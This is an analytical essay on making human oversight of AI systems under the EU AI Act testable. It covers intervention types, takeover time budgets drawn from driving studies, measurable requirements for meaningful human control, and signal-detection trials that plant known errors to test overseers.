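According to DIN, the draft European standard has a clause for each of four interventions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The terms come from Article 14, and their ordinary meanings are enough to show where each one works.

To **disregard** an output is to leave it unused. For example, a pharmacist sees a warning that two drugs interact, knows that the doses are too low to matter, and dispenses both drugs. Disregarding an output fails if it takes effect anyway, for instance because the same software has locked the label printer.

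To **override** an output is to replace it with a different one, as when a triage nurse changes a patient's priority from low to urgent. The override fails if the software recalculates after the next blood-pressure reading and moves the patient back down the list.

**Reversing** an output means undoing it after it has taken effect. For example, a benefits officer can restore a payment that the software stopped and pay the arrears. But this won't restore a home the claimant lost in the meantime. TS 8200 warns that some side effects are irreversible and specifically mentions manufacturing and material processing, where a wrong cut can't be undone.

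A **safe state transition** moves the whole system into a safe condition. For example, a delivery robot in a hospital corridor brakes and waits for a technician. The transition fails if the robot stops across a fire exit.

An overseer who acts too late to disregard or override an output can only try to reverse it and limit further damage. A product with irreversible outputs therefore depends heavily on overseers acting quickly.

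All four interventions become harder when the system is in the middle of a task. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interrupting an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks by itself, from taking over its task. The designer has to decide whether an interrupted agent stops immediately or finishes its current step, and how to undo what it has already done. Suppose a manager interrupts payroll software after it has paid 300 of 500 employees. Stopping there leaves 200 people unpaid, but restarting from the beginning may pay the other 300 twice.

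### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a system is safe only if nobody depends on it to keep running. If a patient can't breathe without a ventilator, switching it off because its AI has produced strange settings could kill the patient. A better safe state would be a fixed, conventional setting with a loud alarm, while staff prepare to ventilate by hand. Stopping a water plant's chlorine pump would prevent an overdose but might send untreated water to thousands of homes.

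Whether a car can safely stop when its driver doesn't take over depends on the road. In the driving-simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025), the car stopped if the driver did not respond within 30 seconds. That was reasonable on the study's straight, empty rural road, but it could easily cause a crash in the fast lane of a busy motorway. Rules for real cars therefore include a "minimal risk manoeuvre", an automatic procedure for when the driver doesn't take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2022 amendment to UN Regulation No. 157 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres.

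A provider may therefore need to define several safe states and specify when each applies. It must also plan for what TS 8200 calls an "out of control state", in which the system can't receive or carry out instructions, for example because communication has broken down. A stop button on a remote screen won't work then, so the move to a safe state has to start automatically.

### The time budget

An overseer can prevent harm only if

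*n* + *u* + *d* + *a* + *s* < *T*,

where *n* is the time they need to notice the problem, *u* to understand it, *d* to decide and *a* to act. The system's own response time is *s*, and *T* is the time from the first warning sign to the harm.

The time a system takes to respond, *s*, is easy to leave out. A stop command may reach a robot almost instantly, but the robot still needs time to slow down. Distance can add delays. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) includes two-way communication links and monitoring information in its requirements for remote control. A slow link delays both what the operator sees and how the system responds to the operator's commands.

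Driving research has the best measurements of the human part of taking control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 papers, defines "takeover time" as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. This covers noticing, some understanding, deciding and starting to act. A 2019 analysis of 520 cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, although the averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

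Some drivers take control much more slowly than the average suggests. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* (2022) reported a mean takeover time of 3.98 seconds, but the slowest takeover took 16.30 seconds. Experimenters often give distracted drivers seven seconds. The average driver in that study would have met that limit with three seconds to spare, while the slowest would have missed it by more than nine. For takeovers that were not urgent, Eriksson and Stanton (2017), cited by Wang and Zhou, reported times between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

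The danger of a collision can keep rising briefly after a driver takes over, even if the driver brakes. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time left before a collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, this minimum came on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

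Liang and colleagues recommend adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. In the studies they compared, the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds. They warn that drivers given too much time may mistake the early request for a false alarm.

#### One case that passes and one that fails

In a simulator study by Tomzig and colleagues, 24 participants arrived short of sleep, and in three of their four drives they could nap before the car asked them to take over. They needed 16.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4 seconds, which was within the 30 seconds they had to press a button on the steering wheel.

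The failing case comes from the track tests by Li and colleagues. At 120 km/h in a tight curve, one car warned its driver 0.47 seconds before it left the lane. The table compares this warning time with the 2019 average takeover time and assumes that each car needs half a second to respond.

| | Drowsy driver, simulator (2025) | Car leaving its lane, track test (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 30 s | 0.47 s |
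| Average takeover time | 16.4 s (measured in 2025) | 2.72 s (published in 2019) |
| System's response (assumed) | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Margin | 13.1 s to spare | 2.75 s too late |

In the simulator, a driver two standard deviations slower than average would need 29.2 seconds to take back control by pressing a button, or 29.7 with the car's response, which is just within the time budget. The budget would be much tighter if it also had to cover driving well. Participants made more driving errors after waking from deeper sleep, and Tomzig and colleagues recommend giving people time to recover before they take over.

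On the track, the car covers about 16 metres in the time available and 91 metres in an average takeover. Even the fastest average from any of the studies, 0.69 seconds, is too slow. From these tests, Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over steering and 4.12 seconds to take over braking. The steering figure looks too low. They calculated it by adding the 0.47-second warning, which they consider dangerous, to the average time left before a collision when their alert test drivers took over in other tests. An average driver would need more than 1.87 seconds just to start steering.

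Even a quick reaction may do little to help. In October 2022, a car on a motorway exit switched off its steering assistance without warning at 111 km/h, 2.4 seconds before it hit the guardrail. The driver braked and steered 1.65 seconds after the switch-off, well under the average takeover time, but still hit the guardrail at 87 km/h.

These figures come from people sitting at the controls. A technician watching twenty robots, or a nurse at the far end of a ward, will often need longer, so a provider should measure how long they take rather than use figures from driving. It should also be careful about assuming that the person is attentive. The car safety standard ISO 26262 defines controllability as avoiding harm "through the timely reactions of the driver", and *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) points out that this presupposes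 an attentive driver.

### When no person is fast enough

To rely on the draft European standard's clause on technically infeasible real-time intervention, a provider could use the inequality to show that *T* is shorter than even a prepared person needs. But *T* often depends on the design. A car with a map could warn of a sharp curve 300 metres ahead, which at 120 km/h gives the driver nine seconds instead of half a second. After an average takeover and the car's response, nearly six seconds would remain, about the same as the average buffer. Real-time intervention may therefore have been infeasible only because of the warning the manufacturer chose.

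If no earlier warning is possible, the provider has several alternatives.

**Limits set in advance** let a person make the decision without time pressure. In the tightest test curve, both cars stayed in their lane at 60 km/h and left it at 120 km/h. A speed limit for such curves would have kept them in their lane, which a half-second warning could not do. But the limit needs a lock so that a busy user can't just raise it.

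With an **automatic fallback**, the system moves to a safe state by itself. Nuclear safety has long worked this way. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, calls for safety systems that keep a plant within its limits without relying on an operator to start them. The fallback must not depend on the component that failed. Neither car in the track tests recognised an overturned vehicle or warned about it, so a fallback triggered by the same cameras and software would not have activated. Separate engineering rules cover emergency stops and safety distances on machines.

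**Delayed execution** makes *T* longer. Suppose benefits software decides overnight to stop 600 payments, and the office holds the decisions until noon. Two officers who start at eight and take six minutes per case can check 80 of them, so the delay helps most if the software puts the riskiest cases first. It is no use if it expires over a weekend or if waiting is itself harmful, as with an urgent alarm. Software agents that produce thousands of actions an hour would overwhelm the two officers however long the delay.

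**Review afterwards** comes too late to prevent the first harm, but more frequent reviews limit how much more accumulates. If a tool wrongly stops 20 payments a day, a monthly review may find about 600 people waiting for their money, while a daily review would find 20.

The last option is not to use the system, or not to use it where a person can't take control within the time budget. This is the right choice more often than a provider would like, particularly if the harm is severe and irreversible and nobody can show that the fallback works. A company can still use the system for slower work.

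### Does it still count as human oversight?

Limits and fallbacks, such as those on a kiln that runs overnight in an empty factory, are safe design but are not human oversight on their own. Delayed execution and later review count as oversight if an assigned person actually examines the decisions and can change them.

Evidence that a system follows TS 8200 is evidence that somebody could oversee it, but the provider still has to show that a person does. The specification allows the controller to be another machine, so a system could meet both conditions for controllability without any person being involved.

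Article 14 requires the ability to stop a system only where that is appropriate and proportionate. The draft standard accepts retrospective review and has a clause on infeasibility, which suggests that a person need not be able to intervene in every action. On that reading, a very fast system could comply if automatic safeguards handled individual actions while a person monitored the overall pattern and had the authority and means to change the limits or suspend the system. It probably could not comply if the only human involvement was approving the limits before launch.

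In its documents, the provider should claim only the protection each safeguard actually gives. If an automatic brake prevents the collision, the provider should test the brake and base the risk assessment on it, rather than on a driver who would have had half a second to react.

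## How can meaningful human control be turned into testable requirements?

Meaningful human control becomes testable when a standard breaks it into requirements that two independent assessors would judge the same way. An assessor can check whether an overseer has the time and permission to reverse a decision, and whether the records show who made it. It is much harder to check whether a system responds to the right reasons, or whether an overseer would actually overrule the system. Someone must also set several of the pass marks by judgment, because no experiment can determine them.

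### What makes a requirement testable

Suppose a standard contained the clause "the operator shall understand the system". An assessor applying it to a hospital's triage tool would not know which staff it covered, what they had to understand, or how well. If the provider pointed to a training certificate and a critic pointed to a confused nurse, the assessor could not use the clause to decide who was right.

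A testable requirement needs five things:

- a named **actor**, who has to meet it;
- an observable **condition**, which an assessor can see happen or fail to happen;
- a **measure**, which turns the observation into a number or a yes or no;
- a **threshold**, which separates a pass from a fail;
- a **context of use**, meaning the people, workload and setting in which the result has to hold.

A testable version of the clause, with illustrative numbers, might read: "The provider shall show that nurses who have completed its standard training, working a normal shift with two minutes per case, mark at least eight of the ten unreliable scores in a set of 50 cases, and wrongly mark no more than four of the other 40." A score would count as unreliable if a vital sign was missing or mistyped. The limit on wrong marks stops a nurse from passing by marking everything.

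The new clause is also narrower than the old one. A nurse could meet it by learning to look for blank fields, without knowing how the tool weighs the other fields. A provider would need several such clauses to cover what people usually mean by "understanding", and would probably still leave something out.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) divides Article 14 into 12 requirements and links eight of them to risks specific to AI, such as overseers who don't understand the system well enough. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum give some sample checklist items. One is that there is a stop button, which an assessor can check by looking. Another is that the overseer has received "adequate training", which an assessor can't check without a definition of "adequate".

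Checklists like this are cheap, but an organisation can tick every box without its overseers catching anything. Experiments show what overseers catch, but they are expensive and their results may not apply in other workplaces. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, using an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result.

### Four properties between philosophy and engineering

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control*, set out four properties that a system should have to meet the tracking and tracing conditions. Engineers, philosophers and designers took the two conditions as given and identified the properties through structured brainstorming. The list is therefore based on expert reasoning, and no experiment showed that these four are the right ones.

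One of their running examples is a hiring system that scores applicants' recorded video interviews on facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on the annual appraisals of the employer's current staff and on interviews with them. The employer sets a pass score, and nobody receives an explanation of the system's results.

**A defined domain of operation.** Car engineers specify an "operational design domain", the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated car is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral part, so that the domain covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. For the hiring system, the moral part might include the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' wish to decide how they present themselves. Designers have to write the domain down and build in limits that keep the system inside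 it, as geofencing keeps a drone out of an airport.

People and the AI need **compatible mental models** of the task, of each other's abilities and limits, and of the reasons that matter. A mismatch between them can leave a car with nobody steering it. In hiring, "competence" is the difficult concept, because an employer and an applicant may define teamwork or creativity differently, and a model trained on old appraisals may represent them in yet another way.

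**Responsibility matched by ability and authority.** A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

A manager with the final say over hiring who simply approves the system's list has authority but isn't using the ability to judge applicants. If the system delivered its assessments after the selection ended, the employer would have no ability to control it.

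**Human actions should be explicitly linked to the system's actions.** The forward link runs from a person to the system. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system, such as setting the pass score, should know at the time that they are responsible for what follows. The backward link lets an investigator trace an outcome, such as a rejection, back to the human decisions that led to it.

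Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, though a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. They don't specify how much of each is enough, which an assessor needs to know, and they think determining this takes careful qualitative study of the particular case.

### Later attempts to measure control

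George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, turned three of the properties into survey questions and compared the answers with what people did. They put 24 drivers in a simulated car that steered itself past slower traffic at 50 km/h. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. In one version, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel continuously. In the other, the driver could take over completely by pushing the wheel hard enough.

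After each trial, drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour. Only one held. Drivers whose steering conflicted less with the car's felt that it understood them better. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure felt that they had more control, the opposite of the prediction.

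The car followed a path recorded in advance, so it could not understand the driver. A manufacturer could therefore raise the "understood me" score by adjusting the steering forces, without making the car respond to the driver's reasons. The sample was small and came from one university, and George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence for the method. Even so, the results are a good reason not to certify control by questionnaire. The behavioural measures were more useful for comparing designs. Drivers who shared the steering throughout reacted faster and kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist.

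A formal model of control appears in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026). It scores five things from 0 to 1: how well the state using the weapon understands it (*U*), can predict it (*P*) and can override it (*O*), whether there is time to intervene (*T*), and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards (*A*). The total is

0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*.

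The weights are illustrative, and the paper acknowledges finding no published basis for them. Adding the scores together is a bigger problem than the weights. A weapon that nobody could override would still score 0.70 if it got full marks for everything else. That contradicts the view of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues that other properties can't make up for a missing one. A standard would do better to set a minimum for each property than a pass mark for the total.

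Work on records is further along. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) specifies four levels of what a provider must record about an AI agent, and an auditor can check each level from the record without access to the system. L0 is what providers already file under the AI Act. At L1, the auditor can put the steps behind a decision in order. At L2, the auditor can rerun one step with a different action, keeping the random elements of the rest fixed, to see whether that step changed the outcome. L3 adds the information people need to attribute and contest a decision. The Act does not currently require L2.

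But more logging doesn't always help. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a log can satisfy the duty to keep records and still be useless as evidence that effective oversight was possible. For instance, a list of timestamped approvals doesn't show what was on the recruiter's screen at the time of each approval.

### A worked example: ranking job applicants

For recruitment, one starting point is *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, in which Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, and the annex on technical documentation, into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. The questions cover, for example, what information and tools help recruiters interpret an applicant's score, and which outputs the provider treats as signs of risk. Punzi and colleagues suggest evidence for their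 sample questions, such as tests that remove one item from a CV to see how the score changes, but they don't specify how good the result has to be. The hiring example from Gaube and colleagues has the same gap, since it leaves recruiters to step in at their own discretion.

The derivation below adds thresholds. Suppose a supermarket chain uses a tool to rank applicants for store-manager jobs. Each vacancy attracts 200 CVs in English. The tool places 20 applicants above the cut-off for interview, and one recruiter checks the placements and can change them.

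| Property | Requirement | Measure | Evidence | Threshold and its basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined domain | The provider shall show that a year of parental leave does not lower an applicant's rank | Average drop in rank between two CVs that differ only in the leave | Test on 200 pairs of CVs | No larger than the average drop when the tool rescores unchanged CVs (evidence) |
| Compatible mental models | The provider shall show that the tool uses "teamwork" in the employer's sense | Overlap between the passages the tool cites as teamwork and those a recruiter marks | 100 CVs that two recruiters mark separately | At least the overlap between the two recruiters (evidence) |
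| Ability and authority | The employer shall show that its recruiters correct wrong placements at their normal workload | Hit rate and false override rate | Trial with seeded errors | Hit rate above 45% (evidence); 70% (value judgement) |
| Explicit links | The employer shall show who set the cut-off and who confirmed each rejection | Share of sampled rejections that an auditor can reconstruct from the records alone | Logs and signed decisions | 100% (value judgement) |

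The first threshold is based on how much the tool's scores vary for the same CV, since a tool built on a language model may score it slightly differently each time. Over 200 pairs, these random differences mostly cancel out, whereas a penalty for parental leave would consistently lower scores. The threshold rests on evidence, but the decision that parental leave should not count is a value judgement, which legislators have already largely made. The technical side of the domain needs its own requirement, for example that the tool gives no score to a CV in a language the provider hasn't tested.

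For "teamwork", a sensible minimum is that the tool agrees with the two recruiters as often as they agree with each other. If they mark the same passages 70% of the time, requiring 90% from the tool would hold it to a standard that the employer's own staff don't meet. But both recruiters might recognise teamwork in a football captain and miss it in someone who ran a large household, and the tool would pass by copying them. Using the employer's meaning of teamwork rather than the applicants' is a value judgement. This requirement also covers only half of the property, so the recruiter's understanding of the tool needs a clause like the one for the nurses.

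The 45% is the break-even hit rate if 10% of the tool's placements are wrong and recruiters wrongly reverse 5% of the correct ones. Among 200 applicants, the tool makes 20 errors and the recruiter adds nine, so the recruiter has to correct more than nine of the tool's errors to reduce the total. How far above break-even a company should aim can't be calculated. A target of 70% would reflect how much the chain, or society, minds when a qualified person gets no interview.

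Testing the third property can also show that reviewers have too little time. A recruiter with an hour for 200 applicants has 18 seconds for each. If a trial shows that recruiters can't reach the threshold at that speed, their responsibility exceeds their ability, and they must either get more time or no longer be held responsible for all 200. The seeded errors should include biased rankings as well as random mistakes. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people chose equally across groups without AI, but with a race-biased AI they chose the candidates it favoured in up to 90% of cases.

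The last threshold is strict because the AI Act gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation from the deployer, and a missing record could deny them that right. An auditor can check this backward link from the files. The forward link is harder to check, since a signature under the cut-off doesn't show that the manager thought about whom it would exclude. An assessor could ask the manager how many qualified applicants the cut-off had removed in trials. If the manager had no idea, that would be strong evidence that the link was missing.

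Many recruitment tools use a general-purpose model from another company. Punzi and colleagues point out that under the AI Act, only the authorities get the fullest documentation of such models, while the firm that builds the tool gets a shorter version and still has to prove that its product complies. Every requirement in the table concerns behaviour or records, so the firm could test them all without seeing inside the model. The firm would have to repeat the first two tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

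### What resists translation

#### The right reasons

Paired CVs can show that a tool ignores parental leave, but not that it responds to everything it should and nothing else, because somebody has to think of each reason before testing for it. Each extra pair the tool passes makes tracking more plausible but doesn't prove it, since a tool could pass every test its provider devised and still mark people down for an unfashionable CV layout.

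Someone also has to decide which reasons belong on the list. A recruiter may want the vacancy filled by Friday (a proximal reason), while the chain wants managers who stay for years (a distal one). Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundaries of a system's domain to stay blurred, and reject checking them with a yes-or-no test. An assessor can still require the provider to publish its list of reasons, explain how it chose them and test each one. Others can then criticize the choice, which is useful even though it doesn't guarantee that the choice is right.

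#### Fairness without an agreed answer

In the supermarket example, suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified. If the tool selects one in five qualified applicants from each group, qualified women and men have the same chance of an interview. But the tool picks eight women and 12 men, so 8% of all the women and 12% of all the men get an interview. The ratio between those rates is 67%, below the 80% threshold in an American rule of thumb.

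The tool could instead pick ten women and ten men. The overall interview rates would then be equal, but 25% of the qualified women would get an interview and only 17% of the qualified men, again a ratio of 67%. A tool that selects only qualified applicants can't equalise both the overall rates and the rates among qualified applicants when the shares of qualified women and men differ. A standard can require the provider to say which definition it uses and to report the result, but an experiment can't show which definition is fair. The meaning of "qualified" may also be disputed, since biased job criteria could explain why fewer women count as qualified.

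In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) chose a fairness measure that compares women and men among qualified candidates, following earlier interviews with job seekers, recruiters and companies. They analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can look at an AI's suggested candidates before searching a CV database themselves. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI, and recruiters who went through the AI's suggestions before searching for more candidates produced the fairest.

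This is more encouraging than the Joint Research Centre's finding that human overseers failed to prevent discrimination. But recruiters chose which jobs to consult the AI for, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. Unlike many employers' systems, the search screens also hid names, photographs and gender. Kaya and Bogers mention the 80% rule only for illustration and doubt that it suits the EU, so a European standard that adopted it would need its own justification.

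#### Willingness to overrule the machine

Gaube and colleagues count willingness to intervene as part of an overseer's capability, alongside authority and skill. A trial with seeded errors measures willingness only in a setting where overruling the tool has no consequences for the overseer. At work, overruling it may delay a shortlist, and the overseer may have to explain the delay to a manager.

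Assessors can't observe whether recruiters have the courage to overrule the system, but they can check for conditions that discourage it. For example, accepting a placement might take one click while reversing it takes a written justification, or appraisals might count reversals against people. Assessors can also compare the trial with real decisions. If recruiters catch 70% of errors in the trial but a later audit finds that they caught only 30% in real decisions, something in the job is making them catch fewer, which could be tiredness as easily as fear.

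Even a formal definition leaves this problem open. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor operations and intervene to substantially reduce AI-induced risks. An assessor can inspect the overseer's preparation and position, but it is much harder to establish whether the monitoring is conscious. The paper also notes that there is no ground truth for what counts as "safe enough".

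### Do measures displace the aim?

An employer that has to report how often its recruiters overrule the tool may set them a target of 5%. The recruiters can meet it by reversing the first few borderline placements each week and approving the rest unread. The override rate would look healthy even though the recruiters weren't providing meaningful oversight. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

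*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection rates, review times and training, as well as reviewing individual cases. It warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight. *Human-controllable AI* adds that focusing only on efficiency and performance may unintentionally erode meaningful control.

Langer, Lazar and Baum argue that without concrete, testable standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can defend whatever it did, in hindsight, as the best possible option. They also expect the uncertainty to hurt small businesses most, which can't afford a compliance department and may avoid AI altogether. In practice, an untestable duty therefore favours whoever can write the most persuasive justification.

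The reply seems right, but it doesn't justify using bad measures, and some are much easier to cheat than others. Recruiters can meet an override target without reading a single CV. To both raise their hit rate and lower their false override rate, they have to tell wrong placements from right ones, which is what their job requires. This pair of measures works only while recruiters can't recognise which errors were seeded, so someone has to keep changing them. Standards writers should prefer pairs of measures like this one to single figures, and assessors should still read some of the files.

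### What a mapping of the AI Act checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to link the Act's duties to verification methods, but it includes no tests of human oversight. It groups the duties under eleven headings and sorts the methods into two types. "Controls" examine processes, documents and safeguards, while "tests" measure how a system behaves under specified conditions. All seven methods for human oversight are controls, whereas five of the seven for technical robustness are tests, including stress testing and deliberate attacks on the system.

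Three of the seven are close to Article 14: confirming that a person can take control at any time, assessing whether operators can supervise and intervene, and checking that the organisation has defined its oversight arrangements. A fourth requires tamper-evident logs. The other three concern users' own choices, such as giving consent or switching AI features off. They do little to help a rejected applicant, who isn't the tool's user. None of the seven deals with automation bias or with interpreting outputs correctly, both of which Article 14 names.

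An assessor using this list on the supermarket's tool could confirm that the recruiter has a working override and that the logs exist. The list would not lead the assessor to measure how many wrong placements the recruiter corrects, or to notice the 18 seconds per applicant. Buscemi and colleagues describe their mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive and expect it to change as standards develop. The most useful addition would be a test of whether operators can supervise the system. The assessor would give operators outputs with known errors, at their normal workload, and count how many errors they catch.

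## How can an assessor test whether oversight works?

An assessor can inspect the controls, records and training behind an oversight arrangement, or run a trial by giving overseers outputs with known errors and counting how many they catch. Inspection takes few resources and can show that oversight is impossible, for example because the override button does nothing. A trial measures how often overseers intervene when they should. But a convincing trial needs more known errors than most people would guess, and overseers who do well in it may do worse in an ordinary working week.

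### Checklists and trials

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum place the possible tests on a continuum from checklists to trials with real overseers.

A checklist is quick to use, but someone has to decide which items to include and how detailed to make them. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that the possible items are endless and can be as detailed as one likes, from the overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift.

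In a trial, overseers monitor the system for a set period while the assessor records whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. The assessor can also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining a score. Such studies need people who can run and interpret them, and one study rarely settles a design question. Results also transfer poorly between jobs. For instance, supervising a vehicle takes hours of sustained attention, while overseeing a hiring tool may take training in moral reasoning.

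Trials cover only the errors that somebody thought to plant. They also can't show whether the night shift has the authority to stop the system, but a checklist works well for checking that kind of thing.

It would be better to let assessors fail a system on a checklist alone but require a trial before they pass it. If a recruiter has no way to restore a rejected applicant, for example, the system fails and no trial is needed. If the system meets every item on the checklist, the assessor still doesn't know what share of errors the overseer catches. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest adding a trial when the checklist gives no clear result, but this seems too weak, because the most worrying case is a system that clearly passes the checklist while its overseer misses most errors.

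General standards for testing AI don't fill this gap. ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI* (2025) lists specialist tests for data quality and models, but none for the people who oversee the models.

### Testing the controls

An assessor should check that human intervention works before testing whether people intervene. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on controllability, has a chapter on verification and validation. In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need.

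TS 8200 divides verification tests into functional and non-functional tests. A functional test normally checks that a feature does its job. At a benefits office whose software recommends stopping or continuing payments, a tester could reverse a decision to stop a payment, see whether the money goes out, and check the next morning that the software hasn't stopped it again. A non-functional test checks how well the feature works, for example how long a reversal takes when fifty clerks are logged in and the network is slow.

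The chapter also covers retrospective validation, which usually means judging a system already in use by its records. The office could count how many of last year's reversals took effect before the claimant missed a payment.

Under TS 8200, control is effective only if it serves a specific purpose with acceptable side effects, uses the right control points and works as intended. A test script could check much of this without a person involved, so passing the test is no evidence that anyone will decide to act.

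### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Overseers must notice an error before they can decide to act on it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to overseers, treating the AI's errors as the signal. Psychologists use this theory as a standard way to analyse how people detect things.

Signal detection theory separates two things that a hit rate combines. **Sensitivity** is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and **response bias** is how readily they report an error. A clerk who rejects every slightly odd recommendation will have a high hit rate, but may be no better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones than a colleague who waits for firm evidence.

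Imagine that every output gives the overseer some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the overseer rejects everything beyond a certain line. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false override rate, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average wrong output and the average correct one, as they appear to the overseer. An overseer who rejects outputs at random has a *d′* of 0. The decision criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the overseer requires before rejecting an output. A positive *c* means they require fairly strong evidence, and a negative *c* means they reject readily.

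A low *d′* and a high *c* need different remedies. If *d′* is low, Gaube and colleagues suggest that the cues to an error may be inaccessible, arrive too late or go unnoticed. If *c* is too high, the screen may be fine, and the problem may be a manager who complains about every reversal.

The method also works for unfair outputs, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker stress that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, the assessor can't sort the outputs into right and wrong, and so can't measure a hit rate.

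An interface can shift people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before deciding, without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with people working alone, those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present, while those who only explored the evidence showed no significant difference in criterion. Knowing more about the subject improved sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion. The participants were solving word puzzles, not overseeing a high-risk system, but an assessor who compared these interfaces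 on accuracy alone would have missed the shift in criterion.

### A worked trial

Suppose the benefits office tests an experienced clerk on 300 past files whose correct outcomes it knows. The software's recommendation is correct in 240 of them, and the office has planted a wrong recommendation in the other 60. At two minutes per file, the test takes ten hours, so the office spreads it over two days.

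Planting errors can be difficult. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a job test in which candidates work with a live AI. When the designers told the AI to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which exposed the attempt. The designers now use code to insert the errors after the AI has replied.

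The office should base its planted errors on mistakes the software has really made, such as ignoring a hospital letter on page nine, because obvious errors would make the clerk seem better at catching mistakes than they are. Some of the 240 correct recommendations should also look wrong at first. Peh and colleagues included true but surprising statements alongside the errors in their test.

The clerk catches 45 of the 60 errors and wrongly overrides 24 of the 240 correct recommendations. The hit rate is 75% and the false override rate is 10%, so

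*d′* = 0.674 + 1.282 ≈ 1.96

*c* = −½ × (0.674 − 1.282) ≈ 0.30.

This clerk tells good recommendations from bad ones fairly well and leans slightly towards accepting them. (If the clerk had caught all 60, *z* would be infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one error, which makes the hit rate 60.5 out of 61.)

Suppose a colleague catches only 33 errors but wrongly overrides only 12 correct recommendations. Both clerks handle 261 of the 300 files correctly, so both are 87% accurate. But the colleague's *d′* is 1.77 and *c* is 0.76, which means the colleague is slightly less sensitive than the first clerk and much more reluctant to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, points out that a single accuracy score can't separate better judgement from greater suspicion.

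The office should also look at which 15 errors the first clerk missed. Peh and colleagues don't let good work elsewhere make up for a serious failure. The office could likewise fail any clerk who misses a recommendation that would cut off someone in hospital, however many other errors the clerk catches.

#### How certain is the result?

If the required hit rate is 70%, a trial with 60 planted errors is too small to show that the first clerk passes. The clerk caught 75% of them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 63% to 84%, so the true rate could be below 70%. If the clerk kept catching 75%, the office would need about 325 planted errors to bring the bottom of the interval above 70%. With the same mix of files, that means more than 1,600 files and 54 hours of work.

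High pass marks are easier to write than to prove. To show with 95% confidence that an overseer catches at least 95% of errors, a trial with no misses needs *n* planted errors, where

0.95*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05.

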